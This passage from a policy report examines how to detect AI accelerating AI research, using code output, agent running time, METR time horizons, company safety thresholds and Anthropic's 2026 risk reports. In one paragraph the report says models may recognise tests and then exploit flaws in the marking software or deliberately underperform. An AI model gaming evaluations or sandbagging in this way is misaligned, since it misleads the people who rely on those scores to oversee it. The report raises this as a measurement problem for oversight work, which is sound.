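Fast growth also makes frequent reporting necessary. If running time kept growing at its August to October pace, it would grow by a factor of about two and a half between quarterly reports, so a company could go from well below a threshold to well above it before anyone outside the company knew. Monthly figures would be more useful and would take little extra work once the logging was in place.

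The rule would need to define running time. It should include time an agent spends generating text or running a tool, but not time spent waiting for a person. Waiting for an experiment to finish is harder to classify. An agent that checks a training run every few minutes is doing a job that a researcher used to do, but one that sleeps for six hours until a result arrives is not. A company could report experiment waiting time separately, so that officials would not mistake sleeping agents for busy ones. Once the ratio passed the threshold, the company could also submit its success rates by task and its own estimate of researcher-equivalents. It would state the value factor it used so that officials could substitute another.

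## How much faster progress a given amount of use implies

Estimating the pace of AI progress from a usage metric requires a model of how research works. The most detailed public estimate converts Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person into a research speedup of about 1.8x.

### Code output, researcher uplift and research speedup

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes her coding eight times as fast, she can produce the same code in 2.5 hours. The week's work still takes 22.5 hours, so she is about 1.8 times as productive.

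That 1.8 is her researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a test for it. A company has a fourfold uplift if it would be indifferent between keeping its current AI help and losing all AI help but having its technical employees work four times as fast, meetings included. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less. If the exponent for parallel work is 0.4, as in the earlier example, a company would need 32 times as many employees to match a fourfold uplift.

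Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress. It is usually smaller than researcher uplift, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast still has to wait for experiments, and the company has a limited number of chips to run them on.

### From eight times the code to 1.77 times the pace

Kwa published the model in July 2026 as a personal opinion, with which some colleagues at METR disagree. It treats a researcher's output as the product of two inputs:

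research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If code output rises by a factor of M while other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI took over much of it. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Anthropic's M for the second quarter of 2026 was 8, so researcher uplift is the square root of 8, about 2.83.

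To convert researcher uplift into research speed, Kwa uses weights from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5, which in this model means more than twelve times as much code.

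The weights help explain how Anthropic could merge several times as much code and still state, in its April system card for the model Mythos Preview, that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress.

The result is sensitive to β. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the same eightfold rise gives an uplift of 1.87 and a research speedup of 1.41. If they spent 70%, the figures are 4.29 and 2.23. The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months. If a few prolific people produced most of the extra code, the median researcher gained less.

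### Why substitution barely changes the result

The product formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. It may overstate how much, because research could need the two in fairly fixed proportions, so that more code soon stops helping. It could also understate how much, for example if researchers can run fifty variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

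Kwa tested both possibilities with a more general formula, in which σ (sigma) describes how easily one input replaces the other. Sigma is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 for the product formula and higher for closer substitutes. For each value of σ, he calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code.

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
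|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift changes little with σ because two effects offset each other. When σ is low, extra code is worth little, so researchers would have written eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free most of their coding time for other work. When σ is high, extra code is worth a lot, but researchers move nearly all their time into coding, so a fairly modest gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

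The data do rule out fixed proportions. If researchers originally spent half their time coding, even instant coding would at most double their time for other work. With fixed proportions, code could then at most double too, but the data show an eightfold rise. Kwa also finds a σ of 0.3 implausible, because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, and they presumably spend more.

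However, this stability is partly a coincidence. To a first approximation, the two effects cancel when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8. Anthropic reportedly put the rise at more than 45-fold for the third quarter in its stock market filing. In the same formula, a 45-fold rise gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if σ is 1 and 12.2 if σ is 2. A government that adopted the model because it worked well for one quarter's figure would have found it far less informative the following quarter.

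### How much of the extra code counts

The model treats every new line of code as equivalent to a line from before 2025. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a script for one chart, than with high-stakes code, such as the core of a training system. When Kwa assumed a much larger speedup for low-stakes code than for high-stakes code, researcher uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

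AI also writes wordier code. In METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI, ten developers provided data on both. Their finished changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI. The interval is wide, and the models were much older than today's. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, reduces it to about 4.4-fold and lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

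Wordiness probably explains only part of the rise. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, the company's code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. Unless newer models are far wordier than the ones they replaced, most of that later growth must be additional code.

Additional code may still have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Nobody would have written these by hand. But he argues that such code can't be worthless. If a researcher chooses to spend an hour producing code with AI that would take 25 hours by hand, rather than an hour on important coding, each of those 25 hours must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of important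 coding.

That argument depends on people spending their time where it helps research most. They may instead build things with AI because it is fun or convenient, or because company policy encourages it. Kwa accepts that this could inflate the estimate and expects the problem to get worse as AI makes coding faster.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, commented on a draft, saying that no single metric can fully show what is happening in the early stages of recursive self-improvement. Rush agreed that an uplift of two was plausible but objected to how much Kwa had concluded from one number. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Putting 2.5 into the product formula gives an uplift of 1.58 and a research speedup of about 1.3.

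Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He also points out that the model counts only AI's help with code. If AI makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Rush's discounts are guesses too, but the trial data don't rule them out, so it is hard to base a legal duty on Kwa's central estimate.

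### What researchers believe about their own speed

A company could ask its researchers about their productivity instead of modelling it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. If the fourfold figure is treated as researcher uplift, Greenblatt's weights imply that research more than doubled in speed, which conflicts with Anthropic's statement the following month that the speedup was well short of a doubling. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold uplift very unlikely.

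The choice of average also matters. LessWrong contributor wunan cites an earlier Anthropic system card in which power users reported a median uplift of two and a mean of more than three. A few very high answers could therefore put a company over a threshold if the rule allowed it to report the mean.

In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by the same factor gives about 2.8, though there is no reason to expect the error to be the same size. Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to their inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

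METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results that point towards a speedup. The returning developers completed tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers in 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR does not trust these numbers, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

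Withholding even a few tasks like that can hide most of the effect. For example, a developer might have eight ordinary tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the saving measured in the trial is 10%.

Agents also made the hours harder to measure, since developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable for these reasons. The heaviest AI users, whose uplift matters most for an alert, are now the least likely to appear in a comparison with unaided work.

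A newer design avoids part of the problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and all of them could use AI. But the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next on a single optimisation problem, not the total uplift that Kwa's model estimates.

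### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026 is the closest thing to a direct measurement of acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most such information had previously come from the companies themselves.

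METR measured the results of research directly instead of inferring them from activity. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

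When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

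The result depends heavily on a few recent models. Mowshowitz reports that adding new internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the data also fit quite well with a one-off jump at the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The acceleration added 0.9 to an earlier pace of 1, so by that guess AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.7. Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

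Anthropic's own estimate was similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, its early warning threshold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

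A rival explanation attributes much less of the acceleration to AI's help with research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Agents were too weak then to explain that change. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same one-time gain arriving later, and METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to it. A one-time gain would leave progress at a steady new pace, so further acceleration in 2027 would count against this explanation.

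If METR is right, researcher uplift at Anthropic must be well above Kwa's estimate for the spring. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the uplift needed to double overall progress. Progress also comes from training on more compute, so algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, or 2 to 3 times once Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's contribution. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researcher uplift must be the square of that, between four and nine. Cotra suggests about ten, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

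Tadepalli treats Greenblatt's weights as a formula for software progress, which excludes gains from larger training runs. If that is right, Kwa's 1.77 applies only to software progress. Cotra's figures imply that software normally provides half to two thirds of overall progress, so overall progress would be only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

### Research compute as a competing cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that this leaves out compute for experiments, which a company has reason to expand as its researchers get faster. If AI doubles researchers' output and the company also doubles their compute, then under Greenblatt's weights labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.46 and compute by a factor of 1.37, which together double it. AI then accounts for about 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%.

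Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, splits the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI into 44 percentage points for AI and 36 for compute. The remaining 20% stays unexplained. AI alone would then account for a speedup of about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

The argument assumes that extra compute costs the same however much a company already uses. In practice, using more chips for experiments may leave fewer for customers or training. If compute becomes more expensive as use grows, the company adds less of it and AI gets more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates, however, that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute use. He also thinks it implausible that Anthropic was slow to reallocate its compute, since AI companies constantly reconsider how to divide it.

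METR and Tadepalli may also divide the credit between AI and compute differently. If a company bought compute only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, METR could reasonably attribute the effect of that compute to AI. Fast progress would warrant an alert either way, but the difference would matter for a rule that applied only when AI caused the acceleration. It would also matter to a government choosing a response, since limiting research compute would be more effective if Tadepalli is right.

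### How many speedups fit one reading

The table gives the research speedup implied by the eightfold rise in code under different assumptions. All rows use Greenblatt's weights and hold compute constant.

| Assumptions about the eightfold rise | Researcher uplift | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as much real code; coding was 30% of research time | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 times as much real code; coding was half | 1.6 | 1.3 |
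| Code 1.83 times as wordy; low-stakes code gained most | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Every line counts; coding was half | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| The same, and other work is 1.3 times as productive | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Every line counts; coding was 70% | 4.3 | 2.2 |

A speedup of 1.2 means a year's progress takes ten months, while at 2.2 it takes five and a half months. If compute grew in step with researcher uplift, as Tadepalli expects, the second column would be the better guide to software progress, and the range would be 1.3 to 4.3.

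The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose a threshold. Assuming every line of code counted, a government that wanted an alert when AI had doubled the pace of research would need to set the threshold at about a sixfold rise in code if coding used to take 70% of research time, but about a 66-fold rise if it used to take 30%.

The other usage metrics are no better for estimating how much AI speeds up research. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. OpenAI's October ratio of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher gives a research speedup of about 1.1 if an agent-workday is worth 0.12 of a researcher's workday and the parallel exponent is 0.4. The speedup is about 2.3 if an agent-workday is worth 0.6 of a researcher's workday and agents lose no efficiency by working in parallel.

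Companies could narrow the range by reporting what share of their time researchers spend coding now and what share they spent before AI. Those two shares, combined with code output, would show how much faster coding has become and how easily researchers substitute code for other work. To measure wordiness, a company could sample AI-written and human-written research code and have an AI delete every line the programs can run without.

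## Capability tests as the alternative trigger

A government could require an alert once a company's newest model passes a set level on a collection of research tasks. With this capability-based trigger, the government would look at what the model can do instead of inferring acceleration from how much the company uses AI.

Setting up such a test takes a lot of human work. Someone has to write the tasks, find out how long skilled people need for them and choose a pass level. The testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. A model with poor tools or too few tokens may fail a task it could otherwise do, and the company would then stay below the threshold only because the test was poor.

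### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It tests different tools for the model on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

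METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long agents run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on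 the rest.

Capability tests appeal to governments partly because a single outside organisation can give every company's models the same tasks, whereas companies define code share and agent counts differently. But coverage is incomplete. After its May 2026 update, METR still had no time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it publishes estimates only after a model is public. A legal trigger would need tests of internal models soon after training.

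### The latest values and their error ranges

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR published new results on November 20. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

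These intervals are very wide for a legal threshold. If the threshold were 24 hours, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could each have been on either side of it. At the current rate of doubling, Opus 4.6's interval covers about 13 months of progress and Mythos Preview's covers nearly ten. A test this imprecise could easily trigger an alert half a year early or late.

METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The best models could do nearly all of those tasks, so only a few hard ones were left to distinguish between models. If a model completes three of five tasks longer than 16 hours, for example, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

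Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. If METR had three experts attempt each of 20 tasks that take 160 hours, the work would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five working years. A single attempt would take a month, during which the best models' horizon would grow by about a fifth. Testers therefore often estimate how long the longest tasks would take a person instead of measuring it.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people considerably affects METR's time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

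The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so a trigger based on the trend might be sounder than one based on a number of hours. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out one source of bias, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Establishing a trend also requires results from several models, so a sudden acceleration could go unnoticed for months.

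Equal multiples of the time horizon also need not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed that range some time ago, but there could be a similar range of almost equally hard tasks among those lasting weeks, for which there is little data.

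### Research judgment and real work

Even a precise horizon would cover only part of research. Chan and colleagues class capability tests as leading indicators of automation but note that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and neglect coming up with research ideas and choosing between them. These skills can be partly tested. In an early experiment they cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two ideas that someone else has written down is far from setting a research programme.

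METR tried to include more of this work in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the update's full title, and part of the reason is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with a choice of research direction. Automatic tests also favour tasks a computer can check, so they cover the work where models improve fastest.

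The update therefore adds tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are improving at this work too. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two accounts may refer to different tasks, but they illustrate how hard it would be to base a legal duty on such grades. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on these tasks to remain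 hard to establish.

High scores also don't carry over reliably to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest scorers on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Naam calculates that benchmark-based horizons at 80% reliability are 41 times as long as those Google reports for its internal work, an even bigger gap than at OpenAI. If that ratio held, a 40-hour horizon on benchmarks would correspond to about one hour of work at Google.

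A government could allow for a constant gap by setting a higher threshold, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Some of the gap comes from the design of the tests. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project. A task that takes them 16 hours might take an experienced employee much less time. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a computer marks it.

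Models also sometimes recognise tests. Tasks like METR's look different from most real requests because they are self-contained and have precise success criteria. A model that recognises a test may exploit a flaw in the marking software, which is one reason METR's reviewers check for cheating, or it may deliberately do badly. Either behaviour makes the score a poorer guide to how the model would work for a researcher.

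### The companies' thresholds

The leading companies' safety frameworks already contain thresholds for AI research automation. For Anthropic, the table gives Cotra's paraphrase of version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8. OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The 2025 wordings may have changed, because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic went from version 3.1 to 3.4 between April and July 2026.

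| Company and level | When a company reaches it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Speed of progress |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Usefulness to researchers |
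| OpenAI, "Critical" | An agent surpasses human research scientists, or AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Capability or speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost | Capability |

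None of these definitions specifies a test or a passing score. Companies have used tests mainly to show that a model is below the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI gave its models coding tasks from its own engineers' work and had them replicate published papers, while Google DeepMind used research engineering tasks that METR had built. Failing fairly simple engineering tasks shows that a model cannot replace a research team, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can, because the tests leave out most of what the team does. Once models pass nearly all the tests, companies have to rely on other evidence.

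Anthropic's definition also depends on the choice of baseline. An earlier version compared progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024, while the current one uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If models improved by one unit a year on average but by 1.5 units in the fastest stretch, doubling the baseline would take three units a year under the current version instead of two. Anthropic clarified its definition in April and said that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. A government that relied on a company's threshold would need to know about every such change.

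### The February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. The model had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

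A survey of 16 people can't establish much. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had said the model could not do a researcher's job, about 17% of its staff could still have thought it could (the upper end of a 95% interval). METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

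METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A lack of public reports would not help assess a model that only the company's staff can use, which is the situation an alert is meant to cover.

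### August 2026 and the factor of two

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic assessed whether AI had already doubled the pace of progress, instead of whether a model could replace a researcher. The report covered the period up to July 15, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It described an unreleased system called Model 2 that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and saw signs of acceleration in automated research.

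The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate of just below two but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review also suggested that describing the acceleration as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's own estimate of acceleration was also about two, with a wide margin of error, so it could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

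Anthropic's and METR's readings of the evidence are both defensible because the threshold did not specify how sure Anthropic had to be. Suppose a company's best estimate is 1.9, with a standard error of 0.3. The company has probably not crossed the threshold of two, but there is a 37% chance that it has. It would trigger an alert if the rule required only that crossing be plausible, but not if the rule required crossing to be more likely than not.

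The lower standard of proof seems better for an alert that only leads officials to look closer, but it can't be too low. When tests are saturated, a company can rarely rule out having crossed the line, so a rule requiring an alert whenever crossing was conceivable would apply to every leading developer all the time. The law could instead require an alert when the probability of having crossed reaches a set level, such as one in four, though companies would still have to estimate that probability.

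Outside review can also be slow. In this case, METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date the August report covered, about long enough for the time horizon to double. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

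The outside check was also not fully independent of the company. Brinsa reports that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but worked from Anthropic's records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so as of August.

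Nothing here suggests that Anthropic acted in bad faith. It gave METR the private report, and its public statement matched its central estimate. The weakness is that the company wrote the threshold, produced the estimate and decided whether the estimate had reached the threshold. A government could separate these roles by setting the threshold and the standard of proof itself and requiring the company to submit its estimate, error range and method in confidence. Officials would then have seen in August that the estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above two, which is a good reason to look closer even if the true figure was below it.

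## Which signal comes first

Chan and colleagues hold that capability tests are leading indicators of automation. If so, test results should change before automation does, and usage metrics look like lagging indicators, because staff can't hand a job to a model that can't do it. But governments mainly want warning of faster AI progress, which comes after automation. Usage metrics can therefore give early warning of that progress even though they change later than a model's abilities.

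### From a new ability to faster progress

A new ability speeds up AI progress in five steps, and different metrics register each one.

| Step | What registers it | What delays the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A model gains an ability | Capability tests | Lack of trust, permissions or tools |
| Staff adopt the model | Agents' running time, tokens and inference compute | Learning which tasks to delegate |
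| Workflows change | Share of work at AL4, interventions per task | Review of agents' work, limited compute for experiments |
| Research output rises | Merged code, experiments run | Training and testing the next model |
| Better models follow | Benchmark progress over several models | |

Missing tools can delay adoption for months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an Anthropic poll of 18 researchers about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. If those four were right, a test of the model's potential could have come three months before people changed how they worked.

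Distrust also delays adoption, often for good reason. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a few of the tasks from its early-2025 trial, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. Developers in that trial were slower with AI, yet their use of it would have raised any usage metric, so adoption of weak tools can come long before any speedup.

Limited compute delays the steps after coding. Agents may write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon, but if the cluster can run only two a day, the last results arrive five days later. Training a new model that uses the findings can take months more.

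### The dated record

The table shows the main series on one timeline. Most of the time horizons come from the newsletter Understanding AI, and most of the usage figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Code per person is relative to Anthropic's level before 2025.

| Period | Longest time horizon measured | Anthropic's code | Delegation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 40 minutes (o1) | AI's share in low single digits | | |
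| August 2025 | 2 to 3 hours (GPT-5) | | | |
| October to December 2025 | About 6 hours (GPT-5.2) | AI's share about 50%; 2.5 times the code per person | | Anthropic's benchmark scores start rising 1.9 times as fast |
| January to March 2026 | 12 hours (Opus 4.6), then at least 16 (Mythos Preview) | 5.8 times | Under 1% of Anthropic's work at AL4 | |
| April to June 2026 | | AI's share over 80%; 8 times | OpenAI's agents start to run for longer in total than its researchers work | |
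| July to September 2026 | | AI's share over 90%; over 45 times | 26% at AL4; OpenAI's ratio reaches 3.1 | Anthropic puts its acceleration just below two |
| October to November 2026 | About one working week (GPT-6 Astra) | | OpenAI's ratio reaches 5.7 | METR puts it at about two |

The order of the signals depends on when the acceleration began, which is uncertain. METR found faster benchmark progress from October 2025, but that doesn't mean AI was causing it from the start. Lorica reports that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates the drastic change to "roughly this summer", about nine months later. A threshold crossed between those dates would therefore have been late if the acceleration began in October, but early if it began in the summer.

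| Threshold | When the figure crossed it | Compared with October 2025 | Compared with summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one hour | Between December 2024 and August 2025 | Before | Before |
| AI's share of code at 50% (Anthropic) | About October 2025 | During | Before |
| Twice the code per person (Anthropic) | By the last quarter of 2025 | During, or slightly before | Before |
| Time horizon of eight hours | February 2026 | After | Before |
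| AI's share of code at 80% (Anthropic) | By May 2026 | After | Just before |
| Agents' running time equal to human working time (OpenAI) | About June 2026 | After | During |
| A quarter of research work at AL4 (Anthropic) | By August 2026 | After | During |
| Time horizon of 40 hours | By November 2026 | After | After |

The level of the threshold mattered more than the type of metric. A one-hour time horizon would have given the earliest warning, but models reached an eight-hour horizon, one full working day, after Anthropic's code per person had doubled. Someone choosing a capability threshold in 2024 would have had little basis for preferring one hour to eight.

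The earliest warning was also the least specific. Models passed the one-hour mark between two and ten months before October 2025, around the time METR's trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. A government that investigated then would probably have found few signs of acceleration at any company, and might have taken the next alert less seriously.

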